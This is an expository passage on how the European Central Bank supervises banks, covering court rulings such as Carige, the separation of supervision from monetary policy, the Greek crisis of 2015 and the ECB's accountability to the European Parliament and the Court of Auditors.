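On the same day in 2020, the General Court rejected a challenge by another bank, which it called VQ. The ECB had fined VQ €1.6 million for buying back its own shares without permission. VQ also wanted to keep its name out of the published decision. The judges held that the ECB should normally name a bank it fines unless the bank shows that this would cause it disproportionate damage, a test that does not depend on how serious the breach was.

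### Carige and the limits of national law

A more consequential case concerned Banca Carige, an Italian bank that had fallen short of its capital requirements at the start of 2018. Major shareholders opposed a plan to raise capital, and seven directors resigned. On 1 January 2019 the ECB dissolved the board and put three temporary administrators in charge. It extended the arrangement several times, until 31 January 2020. Francesca Corneli, a minority shareholder, asked the General Court to annul the temporary administration.

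The dispute concerned the ECB's duty to apply national laws that implement EU directives. The EU directive allows a supervisor to appoint temporary administrators if a bank's situation deteriorates significantly and replacing its management would not be enough. Italy had put the replacement of managers and temporary administration in separate provisions, and only the first mentioned significant deterioration. The ECB had used the second provision and given significant deterioration as its reason.

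In October 2022 the General Court annulled the original decision and its first extension. Lefebvre Giuffrè's *Economic and monetary policy* (2022) summarises the court's reasoning. Judges should interpret national law in line with the directive where they can, but they may not contradict the national text. The Italian text did not include the ground the ECB had relied on. Advocate General Juliane Kokott, the Court of Justice's legal adviser in the case, recommended rejecting the ECB's appeal (MLex, 2024).

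The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed with Kokott and set the judgment aside in July 2025. The Italian provision allowed temporary administration where supervisors expected serious financial losses, and the Court reasoned that a significant deterioration in a bank's situation implies such losses. The ECB had therefore chosen a valid legal basis. The case went back to the General Court, which still had to consider Corneli's other arguments.

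The ruling gives the ECB some protection when a state has transposed a directive poorly. Without it, a gap in one country's wording could have denied the ECB a power that it has elsewhere. But a bank's owners now have to account for a meaning that they might not find by reading the national text alone. Two courts and an Advocate General disagreed about the provision, which shows how uncertain its meaning was when the ECB had to act.

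Shareholders did gain the right to be heard in court. The ECB had argued that the takeover did not concern Corneli individually, since Carige had some 35,000 shareholders. The Court of Justice held that their number was irrelevant because the ECB could identify them all when it decided. The takeover had directly deprived them of rights such as proposing board candidates. Her case could also continue after the administration ended, because an annulment might support a later claim for damages.

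Damages are difficult to win, however. The Malacalza family, formerly Carige's largest shareholders, sought €880 million over the ECB's supervision of the bank since 2014 and the takeover, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU court*. The Court of Justice refused the claim in May 2026, according to MLex's *Banca Carige shareholders lose European Central Bank damages appeal* (2026), but it rejected the General Court's view that the supervisory rules in question gave shareholders no rights.

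## How supervision is kept apart from monetary policy

The Governing Council makes the final supervisory decisions and sets interest rates for the euro area. These tasks can conflict, so the 2013 regulation requires the ECB to keep them separate. Economists disagree about how serious the conflict is, and some think a central bank sets better interest rates if it also supervises banks.

### How the two tasks can conflict

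Suppose a bank has €100 billion of home loans that pay a fixed 3%, and funds them with deposits that cost it 1%. It earns €2 billion a year before other costs. If the central bank raises interest rates to fight inflation and the cost of the deposits rises to 3.5%, the bank loses €0.5 billion a year. A central bank that also supervises this bank, and expects to be blamed if the bank fails, has a reason to raise rates later or by less.

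Monetary policy can also distort supervision. Central banks lend to banks against collateral, which may not cover the loan if the borrower fails. A supervisor inside the central bank may therefore hesitate to declare a borrower insolvent. In a recession, the supervisor may relax capital requirements because its monetary policy colleagues want banks to lend more.

*Institutional Separation Between Supervisory and Monetary Agencies* (Goodhart and Schoenmaker, 1993) collects cases in which concern for banks may have held interest rates down. In the United States, savings institutions had funded long-term fixed-rate loans with short-term deposits, and their weakness affected monetary policy. In 1982 many observers believed that Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker was under pressure to give up his strict control of bank reserves because high rates threatened large banks. In 1992 Britain abandoned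 its fixed exchange rate rather than keep interest rates at 15% or higher. According to a rumour in London's financial district, fear for certain institutions played a minor part in that decision.

Much of this is belief and rumour, since central banks settle such arguments in private. Goodhart and Schoenmaker thought that in Britain, where politicians controlled interest rates, political pressure had distorted them far more than concern for banks had. They also pointed out that some apparent conflicts are really disagreements about economics. An official who wants lower rates because bank failures would deepen a recession is pursuing a goal of monetary policy, even if colleagues suspect the official of wanting to protect banks.

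An earlier comparison had found higher inflation in countries where the central bank supervised banks. Goodhart and Schoenmaker suggested that government control of interest rates, which was more common in those countries, might explain the difference instead. The ECB is independent of governments, so the comparison is a poor guide to what would happen in the euro area.

### Who paid when banks failed

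In their 1993 paper, Goodhart and Schoenmaker also examined how 22 countries had dealt with 90 bank failures, 62 of which ended in a rescue. The figures below compare countries where the central bank was also the supervisor with the rest. Some failures appear in several rows because more than one party paid.

| Source of money | Central bank also supervised (31 failures) | Other countries (59 failures) |
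|---|---|---|
| Central bank | 5 (16%) | 20 (34%) |
| Government | 3 (10%) | 17 (29%) |
| Deposit insurance | 11 (35%) | 25 (42%) |
| Other banks | 10 (32%) | 13 (22%) |
| No outside money | 8 (26%) | 14 (24%) |

Governments paid for bank rescues less often where the central bank was the supervisor, and other banks paid more often. This does not show that central banks were better supervisors, because the sample was small and not random. The paper also suggests that other banks had paid mainly where they formed a close-knit group led by the central bank, and competition was already making banks less willing to rescue their rivals.

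The published version, *Should the Functions of Monetary Policy and Banking Supervision Be Separated?* (Goodhart and Schoenmaker, 1995), extended the survey to 104 bank failures. It found a trend towards rescuing banks with taxpayers' money. This strengthened the case for giving supervision to a government agency, since a government that pays for failures will want a say in preventing them. But Goodhart and Schoenmaker doubted that the two functions could be completely separated, because a bank in trouble may need cash within hours and usually only the central bank can provide it. In Denmark, the central bank lent to a struggling bank, which the separate supervisor then closed, apparently without consulting the central bank.

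### What supervisory information adds to monetary policy

A central bank may learn about an economic downturn from its bank supervisors before official statistics show one. Inspectors who read loan files see early when borrowers are in trouble, and they know which banks are about to cut their lending. *Is Bank Supervision Central to Central Banking?* (Peek, Rosengren and Tootell, 1999) tested whether such knowledge would have improved economic forecasts in the United States.

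American supervisors give each bank a confidential rating from 1 (sound) to 5 (likely to fail). The researchers calculated the share of all bank assets held by banks rated 5 and checked whether it helped to explain forecasters' mistakes about unemployment and inflation. They used forecasts from three private groups and from the Federal Reserve's own staff, and estimated this equation:

actual rate = a + b × forecast + c × S + d × (F × S) + error

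S is the share of assets at banks rated 5. F is 1 for a forecast by Federal Reserve staff and 0 for a private one. If the ratings contained nothing that private forecasters had missed, c would be zero. If Federal Reserve staff had made full use of the ratings, d would cancel out c.

c was clearly different from zero for unemployment, and d was close to zero. When the share of assets at banks rated 5 rose by one percentage point, unemployment a year later was more than a quarter of a point higher than the forecasts implied, and inflation was 1.33 points lower. The Federal Reserve's staff made the same mistakes as private forecasters because most of the staff were not allowed to see the ratings. Adding public figures on banks' capital, bad loans, profits and liquidity did not remove the effect on unemployment, but it left the effect on inflation statistically significant only at the longest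 horizon.

The officials who set American interest rates knew banks' ratings from their own supervisory work. Peek and colleagues studied their votes from 1968 to 1994. When the share of assets at banks rated 5 rose from 0.3% to 1.9%, the estimated probability that an official would vote to raise rates fell from nearly 40% to under 10%, and the probability of a vote to cut them rose from under 5% to 23%. The pattern held when the researchers excluded the banking troubles of 1988 to 1991.

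Officials who were sparing weak banks would also have voted this way. The researchers answered that when many banks were weak, the forecasts had been too low for unemployment and too high for inflation, so it was right to lean towards lower rates. That supports the direction of the votes but does not show that officials leaned by the right amount. The researchers also had ties to the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, at a time when Congress was considering bills to take supervision away from the Federal Reserve.

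The study makes a strong case for giving a central bank access to supervisory information, but a weaker one for making it the supervisor, because a separate agency could share its ratings. The researchers replied that outsiders might misread those ratings. They found signs that supervisors had been reluctant to give the largest banks the worst rating, a 5, so a 4 for a very large bank could mean the same as a 5 for a smaller one. Someone who had helped supervise the bank would be more likely to know this.

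### Article 25 and the ECB's internal rules

The EU's legislators tried to limit the conflict between supervision and monetary policy while keeping the benefits of shared knowledge. Article 25 of the 2013 regulation requires the ECB to pursue only the regulation's objectives when it supervises banks. Its supervisory work may neither interfere with its monetary policy nor be determined by it. The ECB could not, for example, lower a bank's capital requirement just because it wanted more lending in the economy.

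Article 25 requires the ECB's supervisory staff to be separate from its monetary policy staff and to have their own reporting lines. The Governing Council must hold separate meetings with separate agendas for the two tasks. A Mediation Panel deals with disputes over the Governing Council's objections to draft supervisory decisions. The ECB must publish its internal rules on separation and report to the European Parliament and the Council on how it has complied.

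Decision ECB/2014/39 sets out those internal rules (EUR-Lex, 2014). Supervisory staff take direction on their work, such as whether to take a tougher line with a bank, from the chair and vice-chair of the Supervisory Board. They answer to the Executive Board, the six executives who run the ECB's daily business, on personnel and administrative matters, including the number of posts in each department.

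The Decision also restricts the information that supervisors and monetary policy staff may exchange. Whoever asks for confidential information must show a "need to know", meaning that the information is necessary for one of the ECB's tasks. Some kinds of information also require the Executive Board's approval:

| Information | Conditions for passing it on |
|---|---|
| Data on named banks from their regular reports, and other raw data | Need to know and Executive Board approval |
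| Assessments and policy recommendations | Need to know and express Executive Board authorisation |
| Regular reports without the banks' identities | Need to know |
| Totals that reveal neither individual banks nor planned decisions | Need to know |

An economist in the monetary policy department may want to know why a cut in interest rates has not increased lending. The economist can request total lending by country by explaining why the figures matter. To see which banks have stopped lending, or to read the supervisors' opinion of those banks, the economist also needs the Executive Board's approval. The economist must then analyse the material independently instead of adopting the supervisors' conclusions.

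The same restrictions apply to supervisors who want confidential material from monetary policy staff. If the two sides disagree about access, the Executive Board decides. The Executive Board is hardly neutral, because its members also vote on interest rates. One member is also vice-chair of the Supervisory Board and can speak for supervisors on the Executive Board, but is therefore responsible for both supervision and monetary policy.

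### The emergency exchange of 2025

According to the ECB, the separation rules mainly affected exchanges of information in 2025. Departments exchanged bank-level data under a framework that the Executive Board had approved and reviews periodically, which suggests the Board does not examine every routine request. The ECB reported no concerns about separation in decision-making, and nobody needed the Mediation Panel.

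The absence of recorded disputes may mean that the separation works, or that colleagues settle their differences before anyone formally objects. Only the governors and their staff would know which, so the absence is weak evidence of how often supervision and monetary policy conflict.

That year the ECB also activated Article 8 of the Decision, which covers emergencies such as market turmoil that threatens financial stability. In an emergency, supervisors and monetary policy staff must share any relevant confidential information with each other without delay and without the usual Executive Board approval. The ECB cited heightened geopolitical tensions and set a time limit on the exchange. In its account, it did not specify what information its staff had exchanged or how long the exchange lasted.

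There was good reason for such a clause, because monetary policy staff need to know quickly which banks are short of cash if a political shock shuts banks out of funding markets. But the clause removes the main check on the flow of information in a crisis, when the temptation to spare weak banks is greatest. Geopolitical tensions can last for years, and Article 8 itself sets no time limit.

### Shared services and the auditors' criticism

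The Decision allows departments such as information technology, legal services and communications to work for both supervision and monetary policy. These shared services cost the supervisory side €264.6 million in 2025, or 38% of its total spending. The ECB divides the costs using measures such as staff numbers, office space and requests for translation. Sharing avoids the expense of running two personnel departments or two computer systems.

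The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2016 that the ECB applied the separation principle but that its organisation put the appearance of independence at risk. The auditors were mainly concerned that supervision and monetary policy depended on the same people for advice and resources. A single director-general headed the legal service for both, although a separate division handled supervisory law. If the two sides needed different legal advice on the same bank, one side's view might prevail before the question reached the decision-makers. The shared communications department might similarly present a compromise that satisfied neither side.

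Shared services are also exempt from the rules that restrict exchanges of confidential information between supervisors and monetary policy staff. The auditors found that the ECB had not analysed the resulting risks for each service or monitored compliance. They reported no case of a shared service distorting a decision, but the ECB had given them little documentation in which they could have found one.

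The auditors also criticised the Supervisory Board's lack of control over its budget and staff. The Executive Board proposes the budget and the Governing Council adopts it, with advice from a committee of central bank experts that serves both monetary policy and supervision. The chair and vice-chair of the Supervisory Board have only the right to be consulted. The Supervisory Board could therefore be responsible for supervision without being able to secure the staff it needs.

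The ECB agreed to examine the risks of shared services but rejected the auditors' other two recommendations on separation:

| What the auditors recommended | The ECB's reply |
|---|---|
| Examine the risks that shared services pose to separation | Accepted |
| Create separate reporting lines for supervisory resources within shared services | Rejected as costly and inefficient; the regulation's preamble refers only to staff who carry out supervision |
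| Give the chair and vice-chair a stronger role in the budget | Rejected because they already had a strong role and the vice-chair also sits on the Governing Council |

The ECB argued that the regulation requires it to separate only its policy work on supervision from its policy work on monetary policy, not to divide the whole institution, and that shared services do not shape policy. It also pointed out that the treaties make the Governing Council and the Executive Board responsible for the ECB's budget and staff, and that the regulation could not override the treaties.

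The legal point is sound on final control of the budget, but it does not explain why the chair could not have more influence over the proposal before the Governing Council votes. The argument that shared services do not influence policy is also less convincing for legal services than for building maintenance, because legal advice can determine what a supervisor can order.

The auditors had noted that the head of the internal audit team for supervision also had duties on the monetary policy side. The ECB addressed this part of their criticism in 2025 by reorganising internal audit to strengthen the separation within its shared services. The reorganisation raised the cost of legal, audit and administrative support.

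### Greece in 2015

Reorganising the staff does not change the Governing Council, where the same people are responsible for both monetary policy and supervision. This mattered most in Greece in the first half of 2015. While a new government negotiated with its creditors, depositors withdrew their money and the banks came to rely on emergency liquidity assistance, which a national central bank lends at its own risk to solvent banks that have run short of cash. The Bank of Greece made the loans, and the Governing Council could restrict them by a two-thirds majority.

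ECB supervisors considered the Greek banks solvent, so the banks remained eligible for emergency loans. The Governing Council let the ceiling on the loans rise in steps to about €89 billion. On 28 June 2015, after Prime Minister Alexis Tsipras had called a referendum on the creditors' terms, the Council refused to raise the ceiling again. The banks could not have met continued withdrawals, so the government closed them the next day and limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day. They reopened on 20 July, after euro area leaders had agreed on the outline of a new rescue programme and the Council had raised the ceiling.

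The supervisors' decision on whether the Greek banks were solvent and the Governing Council's decision on emergency loans depended on each other. If the supervisors had declared the banks insolvent, the loans would have had to stop, and Greece might have had to leave the euro. Even solvent banks would have collapsed if the Governing Council had withdrawn the loans. The banks' solvency also depended on the Greek state, because much of their capital consisted of tax claims on it. The state's prospects depended on negotiations that the ceiling on loans was bound to influence.

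Critics in Germany suspected that the ECB was keeping insolvent Greek banks in business, while critics in Greece accused it of using its ceiling on emergency lending to force the government to accept the creditors' terms. In October 2015 the ECB found that the four largest Greek banks were €4.4 billion short of its capital thresholds under its main forecast and €14.4 billion short in a severe downturn. These figures don't establish whether the banks had been insolvent earlier, because a bank can fall below a threshold and still be solvent, and because the closure of the banks had damaged the economy and the banks' loans.

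Separating staff and meetings could do little here. A governor who heard in one meeting that the banks were solvent would still know in the next what would happen if they were not. The governor of the Bank of Greece had a further conflict, because the Bank of Greece had made the loans, supplied supervisors to the joint teams and held a seat on the Governing Council.

### Separate bodies or closer cooperation

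Governments could move supervision to a new EU body with its own budget and final authority over its decisions. This would need a treaty change, because Article 127(6) allows supervisory tasks to be given only to the ECB. In a case like Greece, a separate supervisor could judge whether banks were solvent without also deciding whether they receive central bank loans. Critics would find it harder to accuse the supervisor of protecting the central bank, and a bank failure would do less damage to the central bank's reputation. *The ECB's Independence and the Principle of Separation* (Nika, 2020) argues that the current framework, including the separation principle, puts the ECB's overall independence at risk.

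The two decisions would still depend on each other under a new body. The ECB would need to know whether a bank was solvent before allowing emergency loans, and the supervisor would know that its answer could close the bank. A separate supervisor and central bank could also work against each other, as apparently happened in Denmark. Goodhart and Schoenmaker warned that separate supervisors are usually closer to politicians, which might lead to more rescues at taxpayers' expense. An EU body could have stronger protection from governments, but the governments would have to agree on that protection in the same treaty negotiation.

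Others would bring supervision and monetary policy closer together. In *Should Monetary Policy be Separated From Banking Supervision?*, a note for the European Parliament, Whelan (2012) called European politicians' arguments for separation weak and argued that the financial crisis had shifted the debate decisively in favour of a key supervisory role for central banks. The American study also points to a weakness in the need-to-know test. Monetary economists have to explain why they need particular supervisory information, but they may not know that it exists or what it would reveal, a problem the Federal Reserve's forecasters also had.

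More open access to information would make leaks more likely and make it harder to tell whether an interest rate decision was made as a favour to banks. The present arrangement is a defensible compromise for routine work, but its safeguards are weakest in a crisis. The ECB could make the arrangement easier to check, without a treaty change, for instance by disclosing after each emergency exchange what kinds of information its staff had shared, for how long and why.

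## How the supervisor answers to the European Parliament and others

The ECB supervises banks independently of governments and other EU institutions, so the European Parliament cannot tell it how to treat a bank. But the ECB has to explain its supervision to Parliament and the Council. Parliament can question the chair of the Supervisory Board, read records of the board's meetings, investigate suspected failures and reject a proposed chair.

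### Independence and accountability

Article 19 of the Council of the European Union's 2013 regulation requires the ECB and national supervisors to act independently, and requires governments and EU institutions to respect that independence. According to the preamble, supervisors should be free from undue political influence and from interference by the banking industry. If the ECB wanted a bank to close a loss-making division that employs 4,000 people in one region, that region's members of Parliament would have good reason to oppose the closure. But if they could order the ECB to drop the plan, depositors and taxpayers elsewhere would share the risk of keeping the division open.

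Independence also protects a supervisor that is timid, mistaken or too close to the banks. Article 20 therefore makes the ECB accountable to Parliament and the Council. Supervisors who expect to explain a decision in public have a reason to make one they can defend. The preamble adds a constitutional reason for this, which is that any shift of supervisory power from member states to the EU should come with matching transparency and accountability.

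Parliament can punish the ECB's supervisors only in extreme cases. It does not set their budget, and its resolutions do not bind them. The Council can remove the chair for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job, but not for an unpopular decision about a bank. The ECB must first propose the removal, and Parliament must approve it. If Parliament believes there are grounds for removal, it can tell the ECB, which must answer within four weeks.

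The treaties also make the ECB accountable to Parliament for monetary policy, as the ECB has explained, but there Parliament's hold is weaker. The book chapter *Overseeing the European Central Bank in Banking Supervision*, by the political researcher Adina Maricut-Akbik, compares the two:

| | Banking supervision | Monetary policy |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments | Parliament can reject the chair and vice-chair of the Supervisory Board | Parliament gives an opinion on members of the Executive Board but cannot reject them |
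| The ECB's discretion | The ECB applies detailed banking laws, most of which Parliament writes jointly with the Council | The ECB chooses its own instruments within the limits of the treaties |
| Changing the mandate | The Council can amend the 2013 regulation after consulting Parliament | All member states must agree to change the treaties |

Monetary policy is easier to scrutinise than supervision in one respect. The ECB aims for inflation of 2%, and anyone can compare that target with the published rate. Supervision has no comparable target, and a year without bank failures may result from good supervision, a strong economy or luck. The legal scholars Amtenbrink and Markakis, who examined the exchanges between the chair and Parliament, are among those who have pointed out the lack of a clear yardstick.

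### The 2013 agreement with Parliament

The regulation left the details to an agreement between the two institutions. Parliament's effective veto over the 2013 package gave it a strong position in the negotiations. In September 2013 the ECB accepted Parliament's demand for a "comprehensive and meaningful record" of the Supervisory Board's proceedings, according to Agence Europe's *EP-ECB cooperation and information exchange agreement* (2013). The presidents of the two institutions signed the *Interinstitutional Agreement between the European Parliament and the European Central Bank* (2013) on 6 November.

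Under the agreement, the chair of the Supervisory Board presents the ECB's annual report on supervision at a public hearing of Parliament's Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs. The committee receives the draft in confidence four working days before the hearing. It can also call the chair to two ordinary hearings a year and invite the chair to additional discussions.

Members can send written questions through the committee's chair. The ECB must reply as promptly as possible and within five weeks, and both institutions publish the exchange.

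The committee receives a record of each Supervisory Board meeting, with an annotated list of decisions, which should allow it to follow the discussion. If the Governing Council objects to one of the board's drafts, the ECB's president must tell the committee's chair why. The committee also sees drafts of the ECB's general supervisory rules before public consultation begins.

The committee's chair can request a confidential meeting on more sensitive matters, but must give reasons. Only the committee's chair and vice-chairs and the chair of the Supervisory Board may attend, each side with two members of staff. Nobody takes minutes or speaks to the press, and every participant signs a declaration of secrecy each time. A vice-chair who learns that the ECB hesitated over a failing bank therefore can't tell the committee's other members or voters.

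Parliament can also set up a committee of inquiry to investigate alleged breaches of EU law or maladministration. The ECB must cooperate, under the same secrecy rules that apply to the confidential meetings. By October 2018, Parliament had used neither formal confidential meetings nor an inquiry to examine the ECB's supervision.

### Choosing Claudia Buch

Parliament's right to reject a chair came from a compromise of March 2013, according to Private Banker International, a trade magazine. The 2013 agreement sets out the steps:

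1. The ECB publishes its selection criteria and tells the committee how many people applied and how it will choose among them.
2. At least three weeks before making its proposal, it gives the committee a shortlist of two or more candidates. The committee has a week to send questions.
3. The ECB proposes one candidate and explains its choice in writing.
4. The committee questions the candidate in public. The committee and then the whole Parliament vote, normally within six weeks of the proposal.
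5. If Parliament approves, the Council makes the appointment by a qualified majority of the participating states.

In 2023 the ECB shortlisted two candidates to succeed Andrea Enria as chair of the Supervisory Board: Claudia Buch, vice-president of the Bundesbank, and Margarita Delgado, deputy governor of the Bank of Spain. According to press reports that summer, leading members of Parliament's economic and monetary affairs committee preferred Delgado, but the ECB proposed Buch in September. Parliament approved her, and she took office on 1 January 2024.

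Parliament could reject Buch but had no power to appoint Delgado instead. Members who preferred Delgado would have had to vote down a qualified candidate with no assurance of getting Delgado, because the ECB could then have gone back to the original applicants or started again. The veto probably matters more before the ECB proposes a candidate, because it discourages the ECB from naming someone Parliament would clearly refuse.

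The chair's five-year term cannot be renewed, so a chair does not need to please members of Parliament or governments to stay in the job.

### Hearings and questions in 2025

In 2025 Buch attended three regular hearings. She presented the annual report on 27 March and returned on 15 July and 13 October, according to the ECB. Topics included geopolitical risk, the 2025 stress test, the simplification of supervision and the unfinished banking union. In 2026 she presented the next annual report on 18 March and appeared again on 2 July and, most recently, 1 December.

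A hearing normally lasts between 90 minutes and two hours. In the early years members asked about 28 questions at each one, which left at most a little over four minutes for each question and answer, and less after the chair's opening statement. Parliament divides speaking time according to the size of the political groups, so a member who receives an evasive answer may have to rely on a colleague from another group to follow up.

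Letters give small political groups more opportunity than hearings do. Between 2013 and 2018, members of the left-wing GUE–NGL group made up 24% of those who signed letters to the ECB about supervision, but only 6% of those who spoke at hearings.

Members now write to the ECB much less often. The ECB published 39 letters of reply in 2017, while in 2025 Buch answered six written questions, on subjects including bank takeovers, consumer protection and the digital euro. One likely reason is that banks are healthier. Many of the earlier letters concerned troubled Portuguese, Italian and Spanish banks, and bad loans have since fallen from over 7% of all loans to about 2%. Some members may also have decided that asking about individual banks was pointless.

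### From a resolution to a reply

Parliament also comments on supervision in a yearly resolution. It adopted the 2026 resolution, *Banking Union*, on 30 April by 376 votes to 187, with 17 abstentions. The 2013 agreement does not require the ECB to answer such resolutions, but the ECB answered this one in June in its *Feedback on the European Parliament’s resolution on Banking Union*.

| What Parliament wrote | How the ECB replied |
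|---|---|
| Supervisors should monitor credit risk, and banks should keep enough capital | Agreed. It reported a CET1 ratio of 16.2% at the end of 2025 and warned about loans for commercial property and to smaller companies |
| The EU needs comprehensive supervision of non-bank lenders and investment funds, and stress tests of the whole financial system | Agreed that supervision should be stronger, and asked for better access to data, especially on private credit |
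| Stablecoins (crypto-assets meant to keep a steady value) that issuers inside and outside the EU offer jointly could cause runs on EU banks | Supported the view that current EU law does not permit such schemes, and wanted safeguards if legislators allowed them |
| The Commission should review its recognition of countries that do not apply the international capital standards | Urged caution, because a change could affect EU banks' business in those countries |
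| Authorities should simplify reporting, with a central data hub and common definitions | Described its own reforms, including simpler reporting, but did not discuss the hub |
| The EU should establish common deposit insurance | Agreed, and argued that it would not lead one country's banks to subsidise another's systematically |
| Financial institutions and the EU bodies responsible for the banking union should improve gender balance | No reply |
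| Branch closures harm vulnerable and remote communities | No reply |
| Borrowers need better protection, especially of their main homes | No reply |
| The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority and bank supervisors should cooperate efficiently | No reply |
| The zero risk weight for government bonds might be a problem | No reply |

The ECB has a reasonable excuse for omitting consumer protection, which is a national task, and branch closures, which banks decide for themselves. It does not have that excuse for omitting gender balance, since it draws up the shortlists for its own chair, or cooperation with the Anti-Money Laundering Authority, with which it has an agreement.

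The most important omission from the ECB's reply is government bonds. Their zero risk weight strengthens the loop between banks and governments that the banking union was meant to break. The ECB could have addressed this rule even though legislators set it, since its reply discusses common deposit insurance at length, and legislators would have to create that too. In July Buch told the committee that the loop was not currently a supervisory concern but could re-emerge. She used this to argue for deposit insurance and did not mention risk weights.

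Parliament put little pressure on the ECB in the resolution. It did not criticise any particular supervisory decision, and it addressed many of its requests to the Commission or the member states. In the exchange, the two institutions mostly discussed the laws they would like to see, and they agreed on most of them. Parliament did not ask whether the ECB had supervised banks well in the previous year.

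### What researchers found in 706 questions

Maricut-Akbik (2020), in *Contesting the European Central Bank in banking supervision*, studied how far Parliament challenged the ECB's decisions, and developed the analysis in the later book chapter. The sample consisted of 283 letters and 13 public hearings between October 2013 and April 2018. It contained 706 questions on single topics, 337 in letters and 369 at hearings. The analysis classified each question by what the member wanted, treating requests for information or reasons as weak scrutiny and demands for change or sanctions as strong scrutiny:

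| What the member asked for | Number of questions | Share of scrutiny questions |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 296 | 50% |
| Reasons for a decision or conduct | 216 | 36% |
| A change of decision or conduct | 73 | 12% |
| Sanctions | 10 | 2% |
| All scrutiny questions | 595 | 100% |
| The ECB's opinion on policy or future laws | 111 | not counted as scrutiny |

The ECB gave direct answers to 335 of the 595 scrutiny questions, or 56%. For most of the others, it gave a partial answer, promised information later or referred members to another authority. It answered directly more often when asked for its opinion on policy, in 94 of 111 cases. An ECB official argued that these exchanges were useful even if they did not hold the ECB to account, because they helped legislators write better laws.

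Members sometimes asked the ECB about matters for which another authority was responsible. The Portuguese member Nuno Melo sent 12 letters about Banif, a smaller bank that had failed in 2015, and the ECB repeatedly referred him to the Bank of Portugal. But the ECB's Governing Council had limited Banif's access to central bank money before the failure. Because responsibility was split among several authorities, members could not easily tell whether the ECB was referring them to the right one or avoiding the question.

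Members also lacked the information to press their questions. In the 2016 stress test, the ECB let Deutsche Bank count the proceeds from selling a stake in a Chinese bank before the sale was complete. Members asked why in nine letters, several of which copied text from a *Financial Times* article. The ECB answered all nine in nearly the same words. It said that it had regarded completion as a formality, and that Deutsche Bank had formally asked for the exception while other banks in a similar position had not. Many members remained unconvinced but had no supervisory documents to check the explanation against.

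Maricut-Akbik found only one clear case in which Parliament's pressure changed what the ECB did. In October 2017 the ECB published draft expectations on how much money banks should set aside for new bad loans. A bank that set aside less would have had to show that the amount was adequate. Committee members consulted Parliament's lawyers and argued that the ECB was creating obligations that only legislators could impose. They also complained that the expectations would apply from 1 January 2018, less than three months after publication. Members from several political groups pressed the same points at a hearing, and Parliament's president wrote to the ECB. The ECB revised the wording on the burden of proof and postponed the start to 1 April 2018.

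That challenge had several advantages over the Deutsche Bank letters. The draft was public, so members could study it. Their own experts had given them a legal argument, and they pursued it together. The challenge also concerned the limits of the ECB's powers, on which Parliament can speak with authority as a legislator, rather than a judgement about one bank.

The study measures questions and answers, so it can miss Parliament's influence on decisions. A supervisor may change a decision before a hearing because it expects criticism, and no transcript would record that. The lack of changes may also mean that many decisions were sound. The sample ends in 2018, under the first chair, Danièle Nouy, when much was new and several banks were in trouble, so it is a less reliable guide to the present.

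Fromage and Ibrido (2018) judged the legal framework more favourably, arguing that the "Banking Dialogue" between the chair and Parliament could serve as a model for making the ECB more accountable in monetary policy. They compared the rules for supervision with the looser ones for monetary policy, whereas Maricut-Akbik examined what members of Parliament achieved with the supervision rules. Both can be right, since better rules do not guarantee that members will use them well.

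### Secrecy

The most serious criticism is that secrecy prevents Parliament from judging how the ECB supervises. Of the 706 questions, 278 concerned individual banks, by far the most common subject and the one on which the ECB may say least. The ECB refused outright to answer 24 times, citing confidentiality. That figure understates the problem, because Nouy later began to answer such questions by describing what the ECB would do with any bank in a similar position. A member who wants to know why the ECB waited six months before acting against a particular bank learns little from such an answer.

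The ECB replies that EU legislators wrote the secrecy rules themselves, and that secrecy encourages banks to be open with it. An ECB official also said that the public sees only part of the scrutiny. Before hearings, the chair meets the committee's leaders and the political groups' coordinators in private, and participants have described these meetings as much tougher than the public sessions. The ECB learns what worries members even from questions it cannot answer fully, and such questions may prompt it to explain its general policy.

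This reply justifies keeping information about a bank that is still operating out of public hearings. It is a weaker defence of the whole arrangement, because voters cannot tell how rigorous the questioning is in the private meetings. The need for secrecy also declines over time, while the ECB's past decisions remain important for judging its work.

In *Can the European Parliament make the European Central Bank accountable?*, Maricut-Akbik suggests disclosing supervisory decisions after enough time has passed or once the ECB has declared a bank failing or likely to fail. The 2013 agreement already provides for disclosure after a bank has been wound up, but only of information that is no longer confidential. Disclosure after a fixed delay would give Parliament more information. Bankers might become more guarded if they knew their answers would eventually be published, but the ECB could publish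 its own decisions and reasoning without those answers. Maricut-Akbik considers such a reform unlikely because it would require new law and a change of attitude among the ECB's leaders.

### Finance ministers and national parliaments

The ECB also answers to the Council, mainly through the Eurogroup, the regular meeting of euro area finance ministers. The chair presents the annual report to the ministers, who can call her back to discuss supervision. In 2025 Buch exchanged views with them twice, on 12 May and 12 November, on topics such as geopolitical risk, stress tests and the efficiency of supervision. The Eurogroup keeps its discussions confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how hard ministers press her or whether they speak up for their own countries' banks.

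National parliaments receive the annual report at the same time as the European Parliament. Under Article 21 they can comment on it, ask the ECB for written answers, and invite the chair or another member of the Supervisory Board, together with someone from the national supervisor, to discuss the banks in their country. The preamble says only that the ECB "may reply" to their questions. These channels matter because a supervisory decision can lead to losses of jobs, tax revenue and savings in one country, and a national parliament is closer to the people affected.

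National supervisors remain accountable to their own parliaments for their work under national law, and the regulation extends this to their work within the SSM. A Dutch member of parliament can therefore question the Dutch supervisor about a small bank, but has to ask the ECB about a large one. National supervisors must also keep bank information secret, so members of parliament cannot avoid the confidentiality rules by questioning them instead of the ECB.

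### The auditors' access to documents

The European Court of Auditors could remedy weak parliamentary scrutiny, because an auditor can examine supervisory files without making them public. But the Court has narrower powers over the ECB than over other EU institutions. The ECB's statute allows the Court to examine only the "operational efficiency" of the ECB's management. The 2013 regulation adds that the Court must take supervisory tasks into account when it does so.

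The European Court of Auditors and the ECB disagreed about what the auditors' mandate covered. The auditors wanted files on individual banks so they could judge whether supervision worked. The ECB read the mandate more narrowly and withheld many documents, first during the 2016 audit that criticised the staffing of the joint supervisory teams and then during an audit of how the ECB managed banking crises.

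In 2019 the ECB and the European Court of Auditors signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the auditors access to confidential supervisory documents under agreed safeguards. The Court's May 2023 report on credit risk, which Parliament cited in its 2026 resolution, concluded that the ECB had stepped up its efforts but needed to do more to ensure that banks managed and covered the risk properly. Members of Parliament had been unable to reach this kind of judgement about the quality of supervision from letters and hearings. However, the memorandum did not widen the auditors' legal mandate, and their reports are too infrequent to replace regular questioning.

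### Conflicts of interest and later jobs

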